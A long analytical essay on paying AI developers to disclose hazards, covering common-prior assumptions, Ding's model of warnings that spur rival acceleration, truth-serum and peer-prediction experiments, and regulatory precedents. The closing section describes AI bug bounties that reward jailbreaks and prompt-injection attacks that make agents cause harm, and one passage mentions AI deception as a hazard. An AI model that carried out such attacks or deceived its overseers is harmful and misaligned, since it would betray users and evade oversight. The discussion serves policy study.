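Another defence of the common prior assumption is based on betting. If two people share a prior, neither should accept a pure bet from the other, because the offer suggests that the other knows something they don't. People with different priors lack this reason for caution and should want to bet heavily with each other. Most people who disagree about AI don't make such bets, which could mean that they doubt their own probability estimates. But the lack of bets is weak evidence when the disagreement is about extinction, because nobody could collect on a bet that it will happen.

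### When payments become bets

Disclosure payments can create bets that developers otherwise have no way to make. Suppose developer 1 puts the chance of a serious accident somewhere in the AI industry next year at 0.8, and developer 2 puts it at 0.3. They bet 10 at even odds, and developer 1 wins if an accident happens. Developer 1 expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, and developer 2 expects to gain 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, even though the bet only moves money between them.

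A regulator could use such a bet to make an expensive scheme look free. Suppose both developers have evidence of a hazard, and each loses 10 by reporting it. The regulator pays them nothing but arranges an even bet of 25 between them on whether the accident happens. Developer 1 expects to win 15 and developer 2 expects to win 10, so both expect at least to cover their costs. The scheme is interim individually rational and budget-balanced. Yet one developer will be 15 ahead and the other 35 behind, so together they are certain to lose 20.

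Raising the bet to 250 increases the developers' expected net gains to 140 and 90, but together they are still certain to lose 20. A regulator that ranked schemes by the sum of the developers' expected payoffs, each calculated from that developer's own beliefs, would always prefer a bigger bet. Guaranteeing that no honest developer will lose money rules these schemes out, because one side of the bet always loses.

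The same problem can arise by accident. One of the earlier schemes paid a developer 18 for reporting H if its rival did too, and fined it 2 if the rival didn't. An H developer that starts from the first table values this at 0.8 × 18 − 0.2 × 2 = 14, and one that starts from the low-hazard table values it at 10. If the low-hazard table is right, both will receive 10 on average, and the first developer won't make the profit of 4 it expects. The scheme still gets honest reports from both developers, but that expected profit shouldn't count in the scheme's favour.

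Designers can also profit from such illusions. *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage* (Häfner, Pycia and Zeng, 2026) studies auctions in which some bidders may see others' moves before choosing their own. When bidders have different priors about these leaks, at least some of them must be mistaken. A designer who knows how the leaks work can then earn more than the maximum possible in the standard model without leaks.

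The regulator should use each developer's own beliefs to predict what that developer will report. But to judge whether the results are worth having, it is safer to apply one set of probabilities to everyone, and then perhaps repeat the calculation with another. Under any single probability of an accident, the bet of 25 is worth zero in total, which makes the developers' combined loss of 20 clear.

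### What developers think their rivals have found

Almost all the evidence above concerns how dangerous AI is. But setting payments that depend on a rival's report requires knowing the probability that the rival has evidence of a serious hazard, given what the developer has found.

Developers can agree about the risk of extinction and disagree about the chance that a rival is an H developer, or the reverse. Suppose two H developers both think there is a 90% chance that the other's model has the same flaw. Developer 1 thinks its rival's tests would reveal the flaw 90% of the time, so it puts the chance of an H rival at 0.81. Developer 2 thinks its rival's tests would reveal the flaw only half the time, so it puts the chance at 0.45. That is 0.35 below 0.8, and none of the payments based only on reports work with an error of even 0.25. Yet the two companies might give the same answer to every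 question about extinction. Alternatively, one company might put the risk of extinction at 25% and another at 1% while both put the chance of an H rival at 0.81.

A common prior is more plausible for rivals' findings than for catastrophes. Companies publish many test results when they release a model, so a developer can compare its guesses with the results several times a year. Employees who move between companies also bring a sense of how carefully their former employers test. But this experience covers only the findings that companies disclose, and the payments are meant to reveal findings that companies would otherwise hide.

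Companies' views about danger can still influence their beliefs about rivals. A company that worries about deception by AI models may treat a suspicious log as evidence of a serious hazard, while another dismisses the same log as harmless. Each then has to guess what standard the other applies. The regulator can reduce this guesswork by defining H as a specific test result instead of leaving it to each company's judgement.

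Developers may also disagree about what the regulator will do. The median LEAP expert gives a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If restrictions would cost a developer 20, and it thinks a report would lead to them with probability 0.5, it expects reporting to cost 10. If it thinks the probability is 0.75, it expects reporting to cost 15 and needs a larger payment.

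The disagreement that researchers have measured is more of a problem for Trout's insurance survey, because respondents would estimate how likely AI disasters are and would need to share a prior about one another's answers. Schemes that pay on rivals' reports depend mainly on how much finding a hazard changes a company's estimate of a rival's test results, which the surveys described here don't measure. A regulator could start to measure this by asking safety staff at each company, in confidence, how likely a named rival is to get a particular result in its next round of tests, once supposing that their own company had found the hazard and once supposing that it hadn't.

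## How a paid warning affects rival developers

In the running example, one developer's report affects the other only through the payments. Outside the example, rivals may also take a warning as a sign that the developer who sent it is ahead, since that developer must have built a model with the dangerous capability. Ding studies what happens when a rival draws this conclusion and speeds up its own research.

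There is some evidence that AI companies react to news of this kind. OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Charnock and colleagues worry that rivals could react similarly if a developer discloses that it has moved much of its computing power to internal use. Ding acknowledges that it's impossible to tell from public records whether Anthropic's April 2026 warning about its Claude Mythos Preview model changed OpenAI's plans.

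### What the rival learns

In Ding's model, a developer privately learns whether its tests have produced verifiable evidence of a hazard, and whether its research has reached an advanced stage. It also knows the cost of issuing a warning, which comes from work such as outside validation and is equally likely to be anything between 0 and $C$. Only a developer with evidence can warn, and the warning proves the hazard without revealing how advanced the developer is. The rival then either keeps to its planned schedule or accelerates, for example by bringing forward a training run.

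The warning gives the rival a reason to slow down, because a confirmed hazard makes rushing more dangerous for it too, but also a reason to hurry, because catching up is worth more if the sender is advanced. Suppose catching up is worth 10 if the sender is advanced and nothing otherwise, and accelerating lowers the rival's payoff by 5 once it knows the hazard is real. The rival then accelerates only if it believes the chance that the sender is advanced is at least $u = 0.5$. Suppose also that a share $q = 0.6$ of developers with evidence are advanced. If every developer with evidence warned, the rival would expect to gain 0.6 × 10 − 5 = 1 by accelerating, so it would always accelerate.

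Developers decide for themselves whether to warn. If the rival accelerates, an advanced developer loses $K_{\text{adv}} = 4$ and any other developer loses $K_{\text{oth}} = 2$. The advanced developer loses more because it has a lead. Let $b$ be the return to warning, which includes any payment and the developer's own benefit from a lower risk of accidents. If the rival accelerates after a warning with probability $x$, an advanced developer warns when its cost of warning, excluding the loss from acceleration, is at most $b - 4x$. Any other developer warns when that cost is at most $b - 2x$. Advanced developers therefore keep quiet more often, and a sensible rival takes this into account.

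Ding's first theorem says that there is only one equilibrium in which anyone warns. The rival never accelerates after silence. If $q$ is at most $u$, it doesn't accelerate after a warning either. If $q$ is larger, it accelerates after a warning with probability

$$x = \min\{1,\; b/b^\dagger\}, \quad\text{where}\quad b^\dagger = K_{\text{adv}} + \frac{(1-q)\,u\,(K_{\text{adv}}-K_{\text{oth}})}{q-u}$$

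Here $b^\dagger$ is 4 + (0.4 × 0.5 × 2)/0.1 = 8.

An example with $b = 6$ and $C = 20$ shows why the rival's response is random. If the rival never accelerated, both kinds of developer would warn equally often, so 60% of warnings would come from advanced developers and the rival would gain by accelerating. If the rival always accelerated, only 10% of advanced developers with evidence would warn, compared with 20% of the others. Advanced developers would then send 43% of warnings, and the rival would do better not to accelerate. When the rival accelerates 75% of the time, advanced developers send half of the warnings, and the rival does equally well whether or not it accelerates.

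### Paying more for warnings

A regulator that pays for warnings raises $b$. These are the results of doubling it from 3 to 6:

| | $b = 3$ | $b = 6$ |
|---|---|---|
| **Advanced developers with evidence that warn** | 7.5% | 15% |
| **Other developers with evidence that warn** | 11.25% | 22.5% |
| **Share of warnings that come from advanced developers** | 50% | 50% |
| **Chance that the rival accelerates after a warning** | 37.5% | 75% |
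| **Chance that evidence leads to a warning and then to acceleration** | 3.4% | 13.5% |

Twice as many developers warn, and each warning is twice as likely to make the rival accelerate, so the rival accelerates four times as often. A regulator that checked only the warnings would miss this, because the warnings would all still be true and the same share would come from advanced developers. Above a return of 8, the rival accelerates after every warning, so further increases add acceleration only by adding warnings.

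When returns are low ($b$ is at most 2), everyone may stay silent, because the rival would take any warning as a sign of an advanced developer and accelerate. Ding thinks this outcome is implausible because less advanced developers lose less from acceleration and so have more reason to break the silence. The rival should therefore take an unexpected warning as coming from one of them.

### Whether more warnings prevent accidents

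Ding's numerical illustration assumes that a warning lets defenders lower the chance of an industry-wide accident by 3 percentage points, for instance by patching software, and that acceleration by the rival raises it by 4 points. Warnings then reduce the risk on average only if the rival accelerates less than 75% of the time.

Suppose an accident would cost the developer 25. It gains 25 × 0.03 = 0.75 from the defenders' work, and the rest of $b$ has to come from a subsidy. The last column gives the average change in accident risk, in percentage points, when a developer has evidence:

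| Subsidy | Total return | Developers with evidence that warn | Chance of acceleration after a warning | Change in accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 2.25% | 9% | −0.06 |
| 2.25 | 3 | 9% | 37.5% | −0.14 |
| 5.25 | 6 | 18% | 75% | 0 |
| 9.25 | 10 | 34% | 100% | +0.34 |

The best subsidy in this case is 2.25. A subsidy of 5.25 eliminates the benefit of warnings, and a larger one makes an accident more likely than if nobody could warn. Ding proves that the best subsidy is positive only when the developer's own loss from an accident is small enough. Otherwise, any subsidy increases the risk.

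Without a subsidy, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk in this model. The developer pays to issue the warning and may lose ground to its rival, and its only benefit is a safer industry. It would accept those losses only if the defenders' work lowered the risk by more than the expected acceleration raised it. A subsidy, good publicity or a safe harbour gives it another reason to warn, so it may issue a warning that increases the risk. This can also happen without a subsidy if the warning protects the developer's own customers while acceleration endangers other people.

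This is a serious problem for the earlier schemes, which aim to make every developer with evidence report it. Here that would take a return of 24, to cover the highest cost of 20 and the loss of 4. If the regulator published the reports, the rival would always accelerate, and accident risk would rise by one percentage point whenever a developer had evidence. A law that forced developers to publish their evidence would have the same effect without any payment.

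The result depends on the invented values 3 and 4. If the defenders could lower the risk by at least as much as acceleration raises it, no subsidy would make warnings harmful overall. The model also leaves the regulator little to do. A regulator that learned of a hazard could restrict the rival's AI model as well as the sender's, which would make acceleration less attractive.

Ding also assumes that evidence is verifiable. If developers could raise false alarms, some warnings would come from developers who have no evidence and are less likely to be advanced. A warning would then give the rival less reason to accelerate, but defenders would waste effort on hazards that don't exist.

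### If the developers don't share a prior

The developer and its rival both know that 60% of developers with evidence are advanced, and each knows how the other will respond. The finding that exactly 50% of senders are advanced seems to depend heavily on this. Suppose the return is 6 and developers warn at the rates in the first table because they expect the rival to accelerate 75% of the time. If the rival actually thinks that 65% of developers with evidence are advanced, it puts the chance that a sender is advanced at 55% and always accelerates. If it starts from 55%, it puts that chance at 45% and never accelerates. Calculated with the original 60%, accident risk would rise by 0.18 points in the first case and fall by 0.54 in the second. A regulator that didn't know the rival's prior couldn't tell whether to expect the rise or the fall.

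Ding relaxes a related assumption by making the rival's cost of accelerating private. A higher subsidy then slightly raises the share of warnings that come from advanced developers, but it still increases both warnings and acceleration. Everyone in this version still agrees on how likely each cost is, so it doesn't cover disagreement about priors.

The conclusion that advanced developers keep quiet more often is sturdier, because it requires only that developers expect some acceleration and that advanced ones lose more from it. The guarantee about unsubsidised warnings depends on the developer's own estimates, which may be wrong. If a developer expects its rival to accelerate 9% of the time and the rival always does, a warning meant to reduce the risk raises it by one percentage point.

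### A confidential channel

One remedy is to let developers report to the government or to defenders without telling rivals. If these reports never leaked and reached every defender, a return of 6 would lead 30% of developers with evidence to report, rivals would not accelerate, and accident risk would fall by 0.9 points.

A confidential report may reach fewer defenders, though. Suppose it lowers the risk by 2 points instead of 3, and developers can choose either channel for the same subsidy of 5.25. A public warning is worth 6 to the developer and a confidential one 5.75. In the equilibrium where some developers still warn publicly, the less advanced developers always warn publicly, and about a third of the advanced developers that report do so confidentially.

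The rival still thinks that half of public warnings come from advanced developers, but it now accelerates after 6.25% of them instead of 75%. At that rate, an advanced developer expects to lose 0.0625 × 4 = 0.25 from acceleration, which equals its gain from going public. If the rival accelerated more often, every advanced developer would move to the confidential channel, and the rival would have no reason to accelerate. About 29% of developers with evidence now report, and accident risk falls by 0.76 points, compared with no change when they could only warn publicly.

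The regulator has to pay the same for a confidential report as for a public warning. If it paid the 5.25 only for public warnings, a confidential report would be worth just 0.5, and no developer would file one.

Only advanced developers report confidentially in this equilibrium, so a leaked report, unlike a public warning, would reveal that its sender is advanced. Each percentage point of leak risk makes the confidential channel less attractive and raises the chance of acceleration after a public warning by one point, so a 20% risk would bring that chance to about 26%. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), on cooperation between government AI safety institutes, warns that sharing information with more recipients makes a leak more likely. It adds that companies might withhold information from an institute that mishandled it, unless the law required them to share it.

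Some payment rules would reveal a developer's report to its rival. Under the 13-or-nothing scheme, a developer that reports a hazard and receives 13 learns that its rival reported one too. Any payment that depends on a rival's report carries this risk, even if the regulator publishes nothing. The regulator could delay payments until the information was out of date, or base them on inspections, which reveal nothing about the rival.

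Keeping a report confidential works better when the developer can fix the problem quietly than when the government imposes restrictions. If the government suddenly delays a release, rivals will notice and can guess why. Even if the report stays secret, the developer bears the cost of the restrictions, and the regulator has to tell true reports from false alarms. State laws that exempt incident reports from public-records requests therefore limit what rivals learn from a disclosure, but they don't reduce the developer's largest cost, which comes from the restrictions.

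### When secrecy makes a race worse

Learning more about each other can make rivals either more or less careful. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two countries racing to build a dangerous technology. Each can cut corners on safety to improve its chance of winning. Both can be careful if they learn that they are far apart, but both cut corners if they learn that they are close.

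Which effect is stronger depends on how much a small lead matters. In their main example, public knowledge of both countries' capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if small leads are quite decisive. The two are equally dangerous when a lead of 0.1, on a capability scale from 0 to 1.44, gives about a 65% chance of winning. Ding's result is similarly limited to leads that the rival can still overcome. News of an insurmountable lead would discourage the rival instead.

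The Cold War offers examples of both effects. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. Secrecy made the missile race worse. The US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built 40 long-range missiles by 1961, when the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and his co-authors chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it. The model also assumes a common prior, meaning that both countries know the distribution from which their capabilities are drawn.

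Secrecy can also undermine an informal agreement to slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies hold their development to the pace of safety research, each knowing that the other will race if it sees a breach. If new models stay hidden until deployment, a company can build a lead before its rival responds. For example, if safety research advanced at half the companies' top speed and models stayed hidden for a year, a company that cheated would gain a lead of half a year of top-speed progress. Companies can therefore benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps through an outside evaluator.

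*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes a drawback of faster detection. When companies are only moderately confident that their rivals are rational, each may prefer to wait and see whether the other stops first. Faster detection reduces what a company loses by waiting, so it can eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop immediately, though even faster detection can restore it.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models what would happen if every developer published its capability findings immediately. Nobody could get ahead, and developers would slow to the pace they would choose together. In the model, three competing developers would take 69 months instead of 18 to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. Gan points out that real publications are late and incomplete, and that they reach foreign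 rivals. A safety warning is very different from full openness, because it can show a rival that it is behind without giving it the means to catch up.

A regulator could keep hazard reports confidential while regularly publishing measurements of every developer's capabilities. Rivals would then learn little new about the sender's progress from a leaked warning. With the numbers used here, however, the rival would speed up its own development in response to any developer it knew to be advanced, whether or not that developer had issued a warning.

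### Competition and what developers tell the regulator

Competition can also make developers' advice less useful to a regulator that can't check it. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) studies a regulator deciding whether to approve a new technology. The companies know how good their products would be, but they can offer the regulator only advice, not evidence or payments. The company that dominates the existing market has something to lose from a bad innovation, so the regulator can believe its recommendation to approve. The newcomers earn nothing unless the regulator approves the technology, so they recommend approval whenever they would win the new market, even if their product is harmful.

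The dominant company recommends approval only if it would win the new market itself, which becomes less likely as competitors join. Suppose each company's new product has a 50% chance of being better than the existing one, and the regulator approves the technology only if the dominant company recommends it. The regulator then approves it 50% of the time when there is one company, but only 19% of the time when there are five. With five companies, there is a 97% chance that at least one new product is better.

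In Crémer and McLean's setting, by contrast, each additional developer gives the regulator another report to use in its payments. The difference comes mostly from what the regulator can do with those reports. Callander and Li rule out payments and verifiable evidence, so their result supports using at least one of the two. They also set aside an equilibrium in which at least three companies all tell the truth and the regulator ignores any single company that disagrees, because they find it unrealistic that companies with nothing to gain would take part.

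Competition encourages some kinds of safety spending. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing companies, which bear the cost of accidents such as bad advice from a chatbot. Each company invests in safety partly to gain an advantage over the others. If accident costs fall with the square root of the amount of safety data, Tsoy's formulas imply that five companies with moderately similar products would use about 76% more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because its customers keep part of the benefit. Subsidies for safety training can raise the provider's investment without requiring anyone to announce a dangerous capability, so they avoid the signal in Ding's model. But Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and a subsidy for training gives a developer no reason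 to reveal a hazard it has already found.

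## How people and firms respond to such incentives in practice

The calculations so far assume that developers understand a payment scheme, respond to it as the theory predicts and settle on its honest equilibrium. Researchers have tested these assumptions mostly on students and online workers, with prizes of a few dollars. Regulators have tried related incentives on large companies, but usually where they could check what the companies told them.

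### Paying people by the truth serum

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, asked people which names and terms on a list they recognised. A third of the items were fake, which let the researchers measure false claims. In the first experiment, 133 people answered 72 items. In the truth-serum group, the third with the highest scores won $25 each. In the control group, a random third did. The researchers also paid some people in each group 10 cents for every item they claimed to know. The second experiment, with 117 students online, paid people according to their score on each item and raised the bonus for claiming to know an item to 25 cents. These are the shares of fake items that people claimed to recognise:

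| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | 20% | 24% |
| **Control, paid to exaggerate** | 42% | 55% |
| **Truth serum** | 14% | 13% |
| **Truth serum, paid to exaggerate** | 14% | 16% |

The truth serum removed almost all of the bonus's effect. Weaver and Prelec deliberately made honesty worth more than lying. In the first experiment, claiming to know everything would have earned a typical participant an extra $4.17, while a one-in-three chance of $25 is worth $8.33. Trout cites this study, among others, to support his insurance survey. In that survey, the government might have to pay more than $13 million per point to give honesty the same advantage.

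People may have responded to the instructions rather than to the formula. In the first experiment, the researchers told the truth-serum group that an MIT professor had invented a scoring method that rewards honesty, but didn't explain how it worked. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* calls this the "intimidation method" and points out that most studies of the truth serum test only whether people believe such a claim. Weaver and Prelec's third experiment is better evidence that people respond to the formula itself. Its 27 participants saw what their answers earned but were told nothing about honesty, and they claimed to know fewer fake items over time. However, their payments were based on the scores of the truth-serum group in the second experiment, so they were learning to answer like a group that was already mostly honest.

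An AI company would have economists study the truth serum formula before trusting it, and they would notice that it can reward lying once enough respondents lie. In the first experiment, researchers paid the control group to exaggerate. Had they applied the truth serum to that group, claiming to know a fake item would have scored 0.23 on average and denying it only 0.08, because exaggeration was more common than people predicted.

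The truth serum also can't correct sincere mistakes. In the second experiment, 54% of the truth-serum group claimed to know the invented term "interjunction", probably because they confused it with "interjection". A developer that has wrongly convinced itself that a suspicious log is harmless would likewise report L in good faith.

Newer results are less encouraging. Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, asked 877 people whether they agreed with ten statements such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups." They predicted that the truth serum would make people admit to more unpopular views. Instead, average agreement fell from 25.0 to about 23 on a scale from 10 to 50. Paying some of the bonuses halfway through, to build trust, made no difference. Nobody knows what the participants really thought, so the truth serum may have made them either more careful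 or more eager to please. A journal approved the plan before Neville and Williams collected any data, so the result is less likely to come from selective analysis. They note that an earlier, similar study also found no benefit.

*Incentives in surveys* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic, 2022) reports that truth-serum payments had no effect on ordinary answers in a large survey on health and well-being. When an answer was already selected, the payments made people less likely to accept it on the well-being questions.

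A simpler scheme called peer betting has done better. Respondents bet on whether the share of people who answer yes will exceed a stated figure. Someone whose own answer is yes expects more people to say yes, so they bet that way. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, researchers testing the scheme explained the payments in full without hinting that honesty was best. In one trial, peer betting led people to do more unpaid work to find the right answer than flat pay did, but less than betting on the truth itself did. In another, it increased admissions of breaking safety guidance on infectious disease by 10%. That is the closest of these results to a hazard report, but the respondents didn't risk delaying a product by confessing.

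Peer betting relaxes the truth serum's assumption of a shared prior only slightly, and neither scheme includes a way to check the answers. The experiments therefore support using such payments to survey independent experts, who lose little by being honest. They offer much less support for using them with a few developers, because each could profit from predicting the others' answers.

### Learning to give the same useless answer

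*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested peer prediction on 1,988 online workers in 861 games. In the first version, three players each secretly received a sweet from the same house, which was equally likely to be one of two types. One type gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both otherwise gave out gummy bears. Each player then claimed to have received one of the two sweets, and was paid based on that claim and another player's. A player earned $1.50 if both claimed M&M's and $1.20 if both claimed gummy bears. If everyone was honest, players earned $0.91 on average.

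The players couldn't talk to each other, but they could see earlier claims. Over 20 rounds, the share of games in which every player claimed M&M's, regardless of what they had received, rose from 8% to about 46%. Only about 5% of games ended in the honest equilibrium. By contrast, when Gao and colleagues paid people a flat $0.90 per round, two-thirds of them were honest in every round.

Gao and colleagues also tried to make the dishonest equilibrium, in which players make unanimous claims, less attractive. In a four-player version, unanimous claims paid only $0.15 each, while honesty averaged $0.50. Fewer than 2% of games settled on unanimous claims, but none settled on honesty either.

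Everyone in these games knew the correct prior, so disagreement about the prior can't explain the failure. It is also worrying that the temptation is stronger in the disclosure example. In the games, claiming M&M's together paid 1.65 times as much as honesty. Under the payments that protect honest developers from loss, staying silent together pays 2.5 times as much as honesty, even when the regulator knows developers' beliefs exactly.

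The experiment made coordination easy, since players had only two choices and many rounds to learn. It also favoured flat pay, because reporting a sweet takes no effort, and the instructions made clear that a false claim was acceptable. AI developers would make fewer reports, and hiding a hazard could expose them to lawsuits and leaks. But they would have years to learn and expert staff to calculate how much they would gain by staying silent. They could also infer each other's policies from public statements. If the legal risk were small, they would probably find the profitable equilibrium more easily than strangers did in a few minutes of play.

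Schemes that make honesty a dominant strategy can have a similar weakness. Brown, Park and Velez (2026), in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, studied pairs of workers who each privately learned whether they were a beginner or an expert. Honesty was a dominant strategy for both types, but a beginner never earned less by claiming to be an expert. Two beginners earned $2 each if both were honest and $4 each if both claimed to be experts, but the false claims cut the payoff of a third player, who represented the employer, from $5 to $1. Brown and colleagues show that in this setting, every scheme with an honest equilibrium that holds whatever the workers believe also has a dishonest equilibrium in which beginners claim to be experts.

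Brown and colleagues then tested whether people's dislike of lying could help. In sessions with 159 participants, some had to type "I am an expert" to make the false claim, while others typed "Option B" for the same choice. Participants were more honest when they had to type the explicit lie. Changing the rules so that claiming to be an expert was no longer a dominant strategy for beginners had a smaller effect. They also cite an analysis of 90 papers with about 40,000 participants, who gave up around three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

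A regulator could apply this easily, without knowing anyone's prior, by requiring a named executive to sign a statement that the company has found no evidence of a serious hazard, instead of treating silence as a report of L. But the engineer who has seen the log may not be the person who signs. How students behave when a lie gains them $2 is also poor evidence of how a company will behave when a lie would save it $10 million.

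### When explaining the payment makes forecasts worse

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested a scoring rule that pays with a chance of winning a prize instead of with varying amounts of money, which should keep even people who dislike risk honest. They told participants the probability that a red urn had been chosen over a blue one, and then asked them for that probability. Participants only had to repeat the number to answer honestly.

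About 60 people took part in each version of the experiment, over ten rounds. When participants saw exactly how their answer affected their chances of winning $8, 41.5% of answers were wrong. When the researchers said only that honesty gave the best chance of winning, 21.7% were wrong. The difference came from probabilities other than 50%, for which the error rate was 52.8% with full information and 20.3% without it. With full information, the wrong answers tended to be too close to 50%.

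The numbers make a cautious answer look attractive. Suppose the true probability of red is 80%. Saying 70% instead lowers the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, but raises it from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue. The gain is larger than the loss, but the urn is blue only one time in five, so the overall chance falls from 84% to 83%. A calculator that showed the overall chance reduced the error rate to 32.5%, still higher than with no numbers.

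Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, confirmed the bias towards the centre by reanalysing the original data, without testing new people. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) review such experiments in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and conclude that the incentives in the most popular methods for eliciting beliefs discourage honesty.

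An AI company can do the arithmetic, so it is less likely to make the students' mistake. But a false forecast costs little under this rule too. Lowering the chance of winning $8 by one percentage point costs only 8 cents on average. If the same misstatement let a developer avoid restrictions costing $10 million, the prize would have to be at least $1 billion to offset the gain from lying. A regulator also couldn't copy the version that worked best, because it would have to publish its payment rule.

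### Ofgem's menu for cost forecasts

The closest test on large companies comes from Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem. It limits what electricity networks may charge customers, so it needs to know how much the networks must invest. The companies know this better than Ofgem, and they gain if it overestimates their costs.

For the five years from 2005, Ofgem offered local electricity networks a menu of contracts, an approach it later called the Information Quality Incentive. A company's forecast determined its spending allowance, the share of any saving or overspending that it kept or paid for itself, and a fixed reward. On a scale where 100 is the estimate by Ofgem's consultants, these were two of the options:

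| Forecast | Allowance | Company's share | Fixed reward | Result if it spends 100 | Result if it spends 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | 105 | 40% | 2.5 | +4.5 | −3.5 |
| **120** | 110 | 30% | 0.6 | +3.6 | −2.4 |

Under Ofgem's menu, a company did better by forecasting what it expected to spend, whether that was 100 or 120. The menu didn't require a shared prior, because each company needed to know only its own plans. Ofgem could later check the forecasts against actual spending.

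The menu made an honest forecast the most profitable choice only as long as the forecast couldn't influence Ofgem's own estimate of 100. But companies supplied much of the information that Ofgem used to judge their costs, and they returned for a new settlement every few years. Suppose a company expects to spend 100 but forecasts 120, and the padded forecast persuades Ofgem to raise its estimate to 105. Interpolating between the menu's options gives the company a gain of about 5.8 instead of 4.5.

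In the settlements that began in 2013 and 2015, companies generally spent less than Ofgem had allowed and earned higher returns than it had planned. This doesn't prove that companies exaggerated their forecasts, because some of the difference came from real savings and some from costs that turned out lower than anyone expected. Ofgem nevertheless dropped the menu from the settlements that began in 2021, because it was complicated and there was little sign that it had improved the forecasts. The replacement relied more on costs that Ofgem could verify independently.

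Like the energy networks that Ofgem regulates, AI developers are few, large and expert, and they deal with the same regulator repeatedly. A regulator that based disclosure payments on developers' past reports would therefore face the same attempts to influence the benchmark. Its job would also be harder than Ofgem's, because a network's spending appears in its accounts even if its forecast was dishonest, while a hidden hazard may never be discovered.

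### Companies that report their own violations

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced penalties for self-reported violations since 1995. Its conditions are much like those of the safe harbours described earlier, and companies must now disclose a violation within 21 days. The agency can waive the part of the fine that reflects the seriousness of the offence if a company meets every condition, or reduce it by 75% if the company lacks only the systematic audits. It can still recover what the company saved by breaking the rule, and the policy excludes violations that caused serious harm. The policy doesn't depend on a prior, and inspectors can check what a company reports.

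The US Environmental Protection Agency's self-audit policy has produced many reports, but Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found that they mostly concerned minor matters. Self-reported violations more often involved paperwork and less often involved emissions than those the agency found itself. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently been the target of enforcement.

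Both findings fit the earlier arithmetic on fines. A company with a 5% chance of being fined 100 faces an expected fine of 5. Even if reporting would cancel the whole fine, the company keeps quiet when disclosure would cost it 10, but it reports a violation that costs only 1 to fix. A waiver therefore tends to attract reports of the violations that cost least to disclose, and AI developers with the most serious hazards would be the least likely to use it. More inspections help because they raise the expected fine for staying silent.

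Cartel enforcement gives a stronger incentive to confess. Since 1993, the US Department of Justice has promised immunity from criminal prosecution to the first cartel member that confesses before an investigation begins and meets certain conditions. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), Nathan Miller estimated that the policy lowered the rate of cartel formation by 59% and raised the rate of detection by 62%. These figures depend on his model, because nobody can count undetected cartels. Prosecutors can check a confession against documents and witnesses, and they don't need to know the cartel members' prior.

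Leniency works because each firm hiding a shared problem can expose the others. Suppose two AI developers are hiding the same flaw, and the regulator has a 5% chance of discovering it unaided and fining each of them 100. Reporting would cost a developer 10 in restrictions but cancel its fine. If each is sure the other will stay silent, both stay silent, because the expected fine of 5 is less than the 10 that reporting would cost. But if one developer's report would expose the other, each does better to report if it thinks its rival has more than about a 5% chance of reporting. The regulator only needs to know that the developers can't fully trust each other, not exactly how likely each thinks the other is to report.

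Rewarding the first company to report could stop developers from jointly keeping quiet about a flaw in shared software or a common training method. It wouldn't help with a hazard that appears only in one company's logs, because no rival could report it first. Unlike a cartel, which needs at least two companies, a developer can hide a hazard alone.

### Bounties for flaws in AI models

AI companies already pay for some safety information through bug bounties, which reward outsiders who show a company a flaw in its product. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the terms that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered earlier in 2026. A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across many different questions.

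| Programme | What it rewards | Payment | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, general safety** | Agents that cause material harm, for example after an attacker plants instructions in their input | From $250 | The flaw must recur at least 50% of the time |
| **OpenAI, biology** | A universal jailbreak that gets answers to all five test questions | $25,000 | By application, with a confidentiality agreement, for about three months |
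| **Anthropic** | New jailbreaks that get detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions | Up to $35,000 | By application or invitation, with a confidentiality agreement |
| **Google** | Harmful actions by AI systems, leaks of private data, theft of model parameters | Up to $20,000 | Jailbreaks that only produce prohibited content don't qualify |

These amounts may have changed, because OpenAI's biology bounty covered GPT-5.5, which newer models have replaced. OpenAI's general programme had rewarded six reports since July 2025, and its average payment over the latest three months was the minimum of $250. According to the essay, the most likely explanation is that the systems are robust, but it is also possible that too few people know about the programme or that OpenAI defines a valid report too narrowly. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because OpenAI doesn't publish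 which reports it rejects or why.

Bounties need no prior because the company pays only for demonstrations it can repeat, not for false alarms. But the standard of proof can exclude real dangers. An attack that works one time in five falls short of the 50% success rate OpenAI requires, yet someone who tried it five times would have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once.

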